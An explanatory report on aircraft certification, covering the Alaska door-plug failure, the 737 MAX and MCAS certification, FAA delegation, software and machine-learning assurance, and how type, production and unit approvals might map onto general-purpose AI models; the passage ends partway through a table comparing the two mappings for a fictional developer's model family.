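By Funk's dates, the FAA was issuing every new MAX's airworthiness certificate when Alaska Airlines took delivery of this one in the autumn of 2023. The FAA, not Boeing, therefore almost certainly certified an airliner with four missing bolts. The aircraft did not conform to its type design, so the unit approval failed too, even with the FAA issuing the certificates.

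An inspector at the end of the line would have had little evidence of the problem. The panels hid the bolt holes from inside, and the only clue from outside was the gap around the plug. The NTSB found that raising a plug as far as it could go without coming free widened the gap by only about half an inch, which was subtle from the ground. This plug had probably moved much less at delivery. A flight test would not have revealed the problem either, because the plug stayed in place through about three months of airline service.

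An inspector had a slightly better chance of catching the problem in the records, which included an order to replace five rivets but no record of the plug's removal. An inspector who knew that nobody could replace those rivets with the plug shut might have asked how the mechanics had reached them. But that question required detailed knowledge of that part of the fuselage, and the log of messages about opening the plug was not part of the aircraft's production records. An inspector who only checked that each document was complete would have found nothing wrong.

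The defect was easy to see only on the factory floor, for a few hours on September 19. To catch it, someone had to be there with a reason to look, which the removal record was supposed to provide. More thorough final inspections would therefore have helped little unless inspectors took out interior panels on every aircraft, and they would have risked making new mistakes when putting the panels back.

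### The production cap

After the accident the FAA increased its presence in Renton and at Spirit's Wichita plant, began hiring more inspectors, and capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had been building at about that rate or a little below it, compared with 52 a month before 2018, so the cap limited growth but did not force a deep cut.

The investigators learned that production had been rising faster than the company could train people to do unusual jobs. A production cap does not find defects, but it gives new workers time to gain experience. It also gives the manufacturer a strong financial reason to satisfy the regulator, which must agree to each increase.

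Boeing used the period to change how it builds the 737. Workers must now finish certain critical tasks before an aircraft moves to the next position on the line, unless Boeing has assessed the risk and has a plan to manage it. Only people who have completed extra training can start a removal record. New members of the door team must perform each required task ten times under supervision.

The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in 2025. In May 2026 its administrator, Bryan Bedford, backed an increase to 47, which took effect that summer and is the latest reported limit. Boeing's factory now seems to constrain production more than the FAA does. According to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, chief executive Kelly Ortberg acknowledged in late October 2026 that demonstrating stable production at 47 was taking longer than expected. Boeing also expected to miss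 its target of 500 deliveries of 737s for the year, which would have averaged about 42 a month.

### Boeing gets its authority back

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 in alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all of them from the following week. According to Shepardson, the agency said it made the change because its inspectors and Boeing's had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months.

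The arrangement was a reasonable test of whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's. Both groups examined aircraft from the same production lines, and splitting the work by week made it unlikely that either would get the better-built ones. Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would compare the results, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison also could not reveal defects that both groups would miss, such as a plug without bolts behind an interior panel.

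Bedford argued that government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in the manufacturing process. The door-plug case supports that choice, because the missing bolts were easy to see only earlier in the process. Its success will depend on the FAA fixing its audit planning, which the NTSB found did not reliably direct inspectors towards a procedure with a long history of violations. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported similar weaknesses in October 2024, and the FAA's target dates for its responses run as late as March 2028.

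### A new line in Everett

Boeing has built a second 737 assembly line, the North Line, at its Everett factory complex, about 40 miles north of Renton, which had been the only place that assembled the aircraft since 1970. Citing unnamed sources, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* on November 23 that the 737 was now on the production certificate for Everett. Boeing still had to complete the final stages of an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production there.

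Moving assembly to another building does not by itself require a new type certificate, because the aircraft's design stays the same. Approval of a design also does not determine where a company may build it. The FAA certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, in 2026 after nearly 1,000 test flights (Boeing, 2026), but it was assessing the aircraft, not the workers in Everett. To add a model to its production certificate, a company must show that its quality system meets the requirements for that model too.

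After the door-plug accident, the audit should obviously check whether workers on the new line can do the rare jobs as well as the daily ones, and whether they know when to stop and open a record. The result also matters to Boeing's production plans. Ortberg has named certification of the North Line as one of the conditions for reaching 52 aircraft a month, which Boeing now plans for the second half of 2027.

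## How are changes to an approved design controlled?

Airliners stay in production for decades, and their makers keep altering them. Boeing's 737 first received a type certificate in 1967, and the 737 MAX of 2017 was its 12th derivative. Requiring a new certificate for every improvement would give manufacturers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even when they have flaws, but if changes escaped review, the approved design would gradually stop matching the aircraft that airlines fly. Regulators therefore give larger changes more scrutiny, which works only if someone judges the size of each change correctly.

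### Classes of change

Part 21 in the eCFR sorts changes mainly by their effect on airworthiness.

| Kind of change | Test | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | A method acceptable to the FAA, which the company can use before it sends the agency any data |
| Major, by the type certificate holder | Any larger change that does not need a new certificate | Amended or supplemental type certificate |
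| Major, by anyone else | The same | Supplemental type certificate |
| Too extensive to amend | The FAA would have to investigate compliance almost completely again | New type certificate |

Moving a reading light would normally be a minor change, while fitting a new model of engine is a major one. For a major change, the applicant must show compliance much as for a new design, but only for the change and the areas it affects.

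A supplemental type certificate lets a company modify an aircraft that another company designed. Legally, it consists of approval of the change plus the original type certificate, so the modifier must justify the new equipment and whatever it affects, but not the whole aircraft. A holder who lets someone else use the certificate to alter an aircraft must give that person written permission.

Problems can arise when one company's equipment must work with another's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives an example. It reports the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, which the FAA convened after two MAX aircraft crashed. A company other than Boeing held the approval for an optional head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's forward view. The panel could not establish whether this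 display included the warnings that appear when the aircraft's sensors disagree about speed, altitude or the angle of the wings to the air. If it did not, a pilot using it would see different alerts from a pilot using the main screens.

### Which year's rules apply

Safety rules for airliners have changed a great deal since 1967. Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which newer rules a derivative must meet. By default, the change and the areas it affects must comply with the rules in force when the company applies for the change.

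The exceptions are broad. A company may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. When a change is significant, older rules can still cover parts of the aircraft that it does not affect. They can also cover affected parts if meeting the newer rule would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. In each case, the older rule generally cannot predate the version already in the type certificate.

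The FAA considers a change together with earlier design changes when deciding whether it is significant, which makes it harder to get a large redesign approved as a series of small changes. A change is automatically significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Novel features can also require special conditions, as on a new aircraft.

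A good argument for this leniency is that an airliner with better engines and a few old systems may be safer than the aircraft it replaces, and demanding full compliance could stop the manufacturer from building it. But the exceptions can also let manufacturers keep building on an old design indefinitely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no criteria for deciding when a design's basic features prevent it from supporting the safety advances in newer rules.

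### How the MAX qualified as a 737

The MAX had new engines, changes to the structure that carried them, new wingtips and electronically controlled spoilers, but FAA staff had no doubt that it qualified as a derivative. The agency's guidance on when a manufacturer needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or the crew's role as substantial.

The resulting certification basis mixed rules from 1967, rules in force when Boeing applied, and others from the years between. About 40 regulations had listed exceptions. Under one exception, the system that alerts pilots to faults did not have to meet every part of the latest standard. Boeing argued that differences from the previous 737 could confuse pilots who moved between the two.

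That argument depended on MAX pilots already knowing the older model. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots went straight to it, including the first officer on one of the aircraft that crashed. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule then in force, but thought the rule dealt well with separate changes and poorly with their combined effects.

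### How MCAS changed

The most important change was in software. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control computer. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, appeared too high, MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

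Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Christopher Hart, who chaired the panel, said MCAS evolved from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

Boeing's failure analysis of MCAS covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

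Boeing did not update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case and had already studied what it took to be the worst sensor failure. In that failure, one angle-of-attack sensor stops working while the other gives a false reading, and Boeing had rated the result catastrophic. Relying on that study was a mistake, because a catastrophic double failure may be acceptable if it is rare enough. A single false reading is much more likely, and the low-speed version of MCAS made its consequences far worse.

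The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software neither compared the two readings nor had limits on its authority suited to the danger. For the condition that Boeing rated "hazardous", the required probability was 10⁻⁷ or less. Boeing's calculation included a factor of 10⁻³ for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope. With that factor, the system itself could fail with a probability of

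10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

and still meet the target. The panel said this was not a standard approach, because the FAA's guidance offered the factor as a way to choose flight tests, not to calculate system safety.

Boeing also relied on the pilots to correct a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

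4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a crew to manage. It assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

The panel found no studies to support those reaction times, and a NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much longer ones. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic.

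### What the FAA was told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on it. But the description was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The panel concluded that these documents would not have shown FAA engineers how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed version, and it submitted its summary of the hazards too late for the FAA to influence the design.

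One reason was that Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel", in part because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The panel thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out to the FAA. It believed that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the function, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

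The House investigators found evidence of deliberate concealment as well. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, the speed trim system, to avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training. An employee who represented the FAA within the company agreed with the plan. Boeing also did not tell the FAA about the ten-second simulator result, which it had no legal duty to disclose.

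In early 2016, around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. As a result, the FAA specialists who decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand MCAS, and most pilots did not know the aircraft had it.

The changed product rule also did not require Boeing to examine the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had to examine only the change and the areas it affected, and the sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and were not altered by MCAS. But a faulty sensor could now move the aircraft's tail through MCAS. The panel recommended that applicants also examine the areas that affect a change.

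### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a nearly new MAX. According to the House report, which draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations, the sensor gave a false reading on the next flight and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, which cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

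The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it amid confusing alarms. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

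Poor maintenance or a slow response by the pilots would not excuse the design, because airliners have to tolerate a bad sensor and an ordinary crew. Some commentators blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance, and better maintenance or a quicker response might have prevented either crash. The House report acknowledged allegations of poor maintenance and false records at both airlines, but noted that each captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

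Investigators disagreed about whether the MAX had met the rules. Boeing and the FAA suggested that its certification had complied, and the House report cited the crashes of "a compliant airplane" as evidence that the regulatory system was broken. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) said that using a single sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. If the fact sheet was right, the rules were adequate on this point but were not properly applied.

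### From service back to the design

The 24-hour reporting duty for defects that escape the factory also covers failures that have already caused one of the 13 kinds of event listed in section 21.3, such as an engine failure. The type certificate holder doesn't have to report failures that it attributes to improper maintenance or that someone else has already reported. The 24 hours start only when the company determines that its product caused the event, so a slow investigation can delay the report.

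Twin-engine airliners that fly routes far from any airport are monitored more closely. Their manufacturers must report every month on how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. For aircraft approved to fly more than three hours from a diversion airport, with some exceptions, the target is no more than one shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours. The manufacturer must investigate shutdowns that its design caused and advise airlines on how to keep the rate down.

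If a problem makes an aircraft type unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which binds everyone who operates that type. If the agency finds that the design must change, it can require the type certificate holder to submit a correction for approval. The holder must then make the details available to all operators. A fault in one aircraft can thus lead to a change in the approved design and in every existing copy.

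A directive can also require something less than a redesign. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual for stopping an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. The directive did not change MCAS, and the Ethiopian crash followed four months later.

Earlier experience had shown that new instructions may not be enough. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later rode with a US crew who heard the warning and did not put theirs on. After other reports of the same problem, the agency in 2008 also required a briefing before the first flight of the day.

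The FAA calculates how much risk it can accept while operators correct a problem. Because a second accident from the same cause does much more damage than the first, panel members suggested cutting the acceptable fleet risk after a fatal crash to between 10 and 25 percent of its usual level. A stricter limit would have strengthened the case for grounding the MAX after the Lion Air accident, but would not have guaranteed a grounding.

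Grounding is the fastest and most expensive remedy. The FAA prohibited MAX flights on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the EU and Canada had done so. It let the aircraft return in November 2020 with revised software that compares both sensors and limits repeated activations. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesign.

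### Delegation

Boeing's own employees had approved much of the evidence for the MAX. The FAA delegates such approvals through organization designation authorization (ODA), which lets a company run a unit of its own employees to make them. These employees are supposed to judge the company's designs as the FAA would.

The main argument for delegation is that without it, the FAA would have to hire many more specialists, a lot of them presumably from the companies it regulates. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes. Most aviation authorities delegate, and by 2019, US airlines operating under this system had lost only one passenger to an accident in more than ten years.

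One objection is that a company's employees may hesitate to delay its products. The House investigators found several cases in which Boeing's delegated staff failed to pass on important information. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that later caused both crashes. He did not report these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design in response.

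The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on delegated staff. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve difficulties within the unit before involving FAA experts. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of compliance, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

Even so, the panel said that the amount of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if there is enough oversight. For the MAX, the FAA began by delegating acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then passed them to Boeing's unit. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

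Poor information was therefore at least as important as the conflict of interest. A regulator that delegates all but the critical items must know which items are critical, and the FAA got much of that knowledge from Boeing. More FAA engineers would have helped, but they could still have missed the danger if they had received the same scattered documents.

Decisions kept inside the FAA are also subject to commercial pressure. The House report, written by Democratic staff, described several cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 43 percent of the FAA employees who responded said the agency delegated too much, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns.

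### The 2020 law and the MAX 10

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about a design, including the functions and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. That description closely fits MCAS. The FAA may not delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. The law also protects delegated employees' contact with the FAA and penalises supervisors who interfere with their work.

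The law left both delegation and the derivative route in place. On October 20, 2026, the FAA approved the 737 MAX 10 by amending the 737's type certificate again. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is the first commercial aircraft certified under the law's full requirements, which include additional safety assessments and evaluations of how crews interact with the aircraft. Testing took more than 2,000 hours in flight and 1,000 on the ground.

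The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, and its approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. Newly certificated 737s must have enhanced angle-of-attack and crew-alerting protections from October 2027, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash. The changes include a system for handling false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings, so that crews no longer have to work through continuous false alarms caused by a bad sensor. These changes are separate from the MCAS correction, which every MAX needed before it could return to service.

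## How do aviation regulators certify software and machine learning?

MCAS was software, and the FAA had approved it as part of the 737 MAX's design. The usual standard for developing flight software is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard under the name ED-12C. The FAA and EASA both accept this standard, though a company may propose another method.

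### Assurance levels and traceability

DO-178C starts from the aircraft's safety assessment, which rates how severe the effects of each possible failure would be. The software's assurance level depends on the most severe effect it could cause or contribute to. A higher level means more objectives to meet, more thorough testing, and more checks by someone other than the author.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
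|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every branch, and the separate effect of every condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | No minimum |

Suppose a line of code extends the spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Level B requires two tests, one in which the spoilers extend and one in which they do not. Level A requires three, because the tester must also show that each condition matters by itself. In the first test both conditions are true, in the second only the wheels condition is false, and in the third only the throttle condition is false.

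Engineers derive detailed software requirements from those of the aircraft's systems, then write code to satisfy them. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), DO-178 works on the principle that every line of code must trace to a requirement, and every requirement to code. Checking both directions reveals requirements that programmers forgot and code that nobody asked for.

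No assurance level corresponds to a failure rate. Because software errors do not occur at random, engineers leave software failure rates out of the calculations behind the one-in-a-billion target. The evidence for Level A software is that its developers worked with great care and tested it thoroughly.

That evidence is weaker if the requirements are wrong. The requirements for MCAS allowed it to act on data from a single sensor, so code that met them was still dangerous.

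### Software in the three approvals

The approved version of the software is part of the type design. The company keeps an index of the source files, the instructions for building the program from them, and the program's part number. A new version is a design change, which the company must classify and get approved like any other.

Manufacturing the software means copying it. A technician loads the file onto the aircraft's computer and confirms the part number. A checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, exposes copying errors because changing even one bit almost always changes the checksum. An inspector checking that an aircraft's software conforms to the design needs to know only that the right version is on board, so nobody retests the software's logic on every aircraft.

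### Why learned models do not fit

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. An engineer can trace those lines to a requirement, and running the network on a single test photograph may execute nearly all of them. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and an engineer cannot trace the value of any one of its several million weights to a requirement.

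The committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning identified the same gap. Its presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describes the network's "low level design" as produced by the machine, and engineers cannot trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. They can still require a system to find runways, but they lose the chain of smaller requirements linking that requirement to the numbers in the network that meet it.

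Testing is also less informative for neural networks than for ordinary code. A programmer can read ordinary code to see which inputs it treats alike, then test one example of each kind. As Gariel and colleagues note, a neural network can produce very different outputs for two nearly identical images, so success on one image is weak evidence that the network will succeed on the next.

### Learning assurance

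EASA developed its approach with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, the two defined a "learning assurance" framework in a joint study. Their test case was a camera-based landing aid. A neural network estimated whether the image contained a runway and where its four corners were, and other software used the corners to guide the approach.

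EASA's 2024 concept paper defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must meet its requirements, work on data it was not trained on and tolerate disturbances. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is a W, because developers verify the model once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware.

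The developer first defines the operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which the model must work. For a runway detector, these include the runway's size and surface, the aircraft's distance and angle, the light, the weather and the type of camera. Gariel and colleagues, who worked on a similar system for spotting other aircraft, say the developer should also estimate how often each condition occurs. If the domain excludes snow-covered runways, the pilot or another system has to recognise snow and ignore the detector.

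**Data.** The developer needs images that cover the domain's conditions, have correct labels and can be traced to their origin. The developer trains the model on one set of images, compares versions on a second and reserves a third for the final test. Gariel and colleagues recommend taking the test images on separate flights, and preferably having an independent party collect them. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a model trained on one could score well on the next without having learned much about runways.

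Before training, the developer chooses the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the performance targets. According to Gariel and colleagues' summary, the EASA and Daedalean study recommended that training be repeatable and converge on a stable result. If a company cannot reproduce its model, a reviewer will have trouble confirming that the recorded data and settings produced it.

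The developer then tests the trained model on the reserved images. An average score is not enough, because a detector that is right 99 percent of the time overall might miss most runways at dusk. The developer also checks that small changes to an image do not cause large changes in the output.

EASA's objectives include a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data. A basic result from statistics gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

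true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of independent training images and N is the number of different models that training could have produced. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million images, the last term comes to about 3.3. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound is useless. More refined bounds are tighter, but they are often still too loose for large networks.

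Testing the model on the reserved images is more useful. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the error rate is below one in ten million by the same method would take about 30 million images without a mistake. A landing system can combine many frames from one approach, which reduces the effect of random errors. But unusual markings that cause an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so developers cannot multiply the error probabilities as if the frames were independent.

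Developers often train a model on powerful computers and then shrink it to run on a small one on the aircraft, for instance by rounding the weights. The rounded model is technically a different model, so the developer must verify it again on the flight hardware and check its speed and memory use. The usual tests of the whole system against its requirements then apply.

EASA accepts that these steps may not fully explain a model's behaviour and expects developers to address the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a monitor that limits what the model can do. Daedalean has tried its landing guidance in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, but Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection as the likely first approvals.

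### When every answer can be checked

For some tasks, developers can do better than sampling. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) studies ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in large tables. Even a heavily reduced version of one table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while recent flight management computers have about 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of the advice in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

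The researchers at the German Aerospace Center trained networks on the tables of two simplified versions of the system. They checked the networks' outputs against every table entry and stored the errors in a small correction table that overrides the network. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and the correction table corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

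This method works because the original table gives the correct answer for every entry. No equivalent table exists for photographs of runways, so a developer has to rely on samples and argue that they represent the operating domain.

### Frozen and adaptive models

All of this evidence applies to one particular set of weights. A frozen model keeps those weights after training, so every aircraft can carry the same model. An adaptive model keeps learning in service, so two aircraft that left the factory with identical models might behave differently a month later, and neither would match what the regulator examined. Gariel and colleagues exclude adaptive models from their framework for this reason.

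The FAA makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US industry group, says in its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that current certification will largely suit learned AI, while learning AI needs new approaches. The claim about learned AI is optimistic, since an industry committee has spent years working on a new standard for learned models alone.

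The manufacturer can still improve a frozen model by collecting images from service, retraining it on the ground and submitting the result as a design change.

### Where the rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

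In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and "advanced automation", which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that the draft covers large language models under strict limits. It also quotes EASA as saying that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, cannot currently be certified.

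The industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. The joint committee began work in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. The first issue will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples.

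It will also go no higher than Level C. EASA's 2024 paper sets the same initial limit for such models, and allows only Level D for models that learn without labels. For now, neither document provides a way to certify a learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The FAA's roadmap consists of principles and planned work, not certification requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, says it is still unclear how to certify these systems with confidence.

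### Is training design or manufacture?

EASA and the standards committee both treat training as design work, though neither addresses this question directly. EASA presents learning assurance as an extension of development assurance, the existing method for controlling mistakes during development, and places learning in the "design-level layers" of a system. Its chapter on organisations uses a design organisation as the example. The concept paper also discusses aircraft production, but as a place to use AI, for instance to find damage in X-ray images.

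The committee similarly describes a trained network as a low-level design. In its view, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

Training resembles manufacture in some respects. A training run follows a specification, and two runs of the same plan can produce different weights. Regulators also want evidence about the training process, much as they do for a factory. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

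The FAA approves a factory's process so that it can examine each later product less closely. Learning assurance has a different purpose, because the developer must still verify the particular model that training produced, which the factory then copies exactly. If the company repeated the training run and got different weights, it would have to verify the new version, even if it had followed the same plan. Applying aviation's practice to general-purpose AI would therefore mean treating the finished weights as part of the design, not as a unit built from it.

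## What would be the design, the factory and the unit in AI?

Aviation regulators treat a trained network as part of an aircraft's design, but so far they have only had to consider networks as components of a larger machine. A general-purpose model is not built as part of a larger machine, so a regulator that wanted to apply the three approvals to AI would first have to decide what each one covers. There are at least two reasonable answers.

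| Aviation | Plan mapping | Weights mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Type design | Training plan | Trained weights |
| Production system | Training process | Copying the weights and serving them to users |
| Individual aircraft | Each trained model | Each deployment configuration |

The choice of mapping changes the purpose of a test. Alp distinguishes tests that show a design complies with the rules from checks that a finished product matches its design and is safe to operate. Suppose evaluators ask a new model for help with a nerve agent to see whether it refuses. Under the weights mapping, they are testing a design, as pilots do when they shut down an engine to measure the climb. Under the plan mapping, they are inspecting a finished unit, which is awkward because a training plan does not list what the model will refuse, whereas an aircraft's drawings show an inspector where every bolt belongs.

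### How well each mapping fits

Separate approvals make sense in aviation because manufacturers build many aircraft from one design, the design largely determines how they behave, manufacturing defects differ from one aircraft to the next, and tests on a few prototypes are good evidence about the rest.

The plan mapping fits badly because it usually gives only one unit per design. Design approval began as a way to avoid repeating the same engineering analysis for every aircraft, but a developer normally carries out a large training plan only once. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, put the cost of training the most capable ones at over a hundred million dollars. A company that wants a second copy can duplicate the weights for almost nothing. The weights mapping is closer to aviation in this respect, since one set of weights can run on thousands of servers and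 in thousands of products.

The weights also determine behaviour much more closely than the plan does. Two runs of one plan can produce models that behave differently, and nobody can work out how a model will behave from its list of data and reward signals. But the weights don't fully determine behaviour either. Anthropic, a US developer, offers one set of weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its consumer app improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A regulator that approved only the weights would know the model's capabilities, but not what a member of the public could get it to do.

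The plan mapping works best for defects. A training run can depart from its plan, for instance because an engineer loads the wrong version of a dataset or a bug makes the grading software reward bad answers. The resulting model may then be faulty even though the plan was sound, just as one Boeing aircraft lacked four bolts that its approved design included. Unlike the missing bolts, the mistake spreads to every copy of the model. Under the weights mapping, production defects are mostly installation faults. Copies of the weights file are almost always identical, and a checksum catches the exceptions, but a server may run a more heavily rounded version of the weights, or someone may leave a safeguard switched off in one product.

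Testing one copy of the weights gives excellent evidence about all other copies that run on the same software, but weaker evidence about other configurations. In line with this, Anthropic tested Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to measure what ordinary users would experience, and it stated which one each result came from. Under the plan mapping, tests on one trained model would have to serve as evidence about the next model from the same plan, which works only if training runs produce similar models.

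The weights mapping's own weak point is its unit. Two aircraft are separate units because workers built them separately, whereas two deployment configurations are separate because somebody chose different prompts, tools or safeguards, which in aviation would be part of the design. The literal counterpart of an aircraft would be one copy of the weights on one server, but certifying thousands of identical files would add little to a checksum. If each configuration is the unit instead, approving it is partly a second design review.

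### One model family, counted both ways

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkspur, trains a base model with 500 billion weights in one pretraining run. The run uses 100 trillion tokens and therefore about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody uses the base model directly. Larkspur post-trains copies of it in three different ways.

The first variant is an assistant for a public app. Another is a coding model that Larkspur offers through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. API customers can also have it fine-tuned on their own data, and 400 do. The last variant is a research model that rarely refuses anything. Larkspur does not release it, but its staff use it to write training code and run experiments.

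| Approval | Plan mapping | Weights mapping |
|---|---|---|
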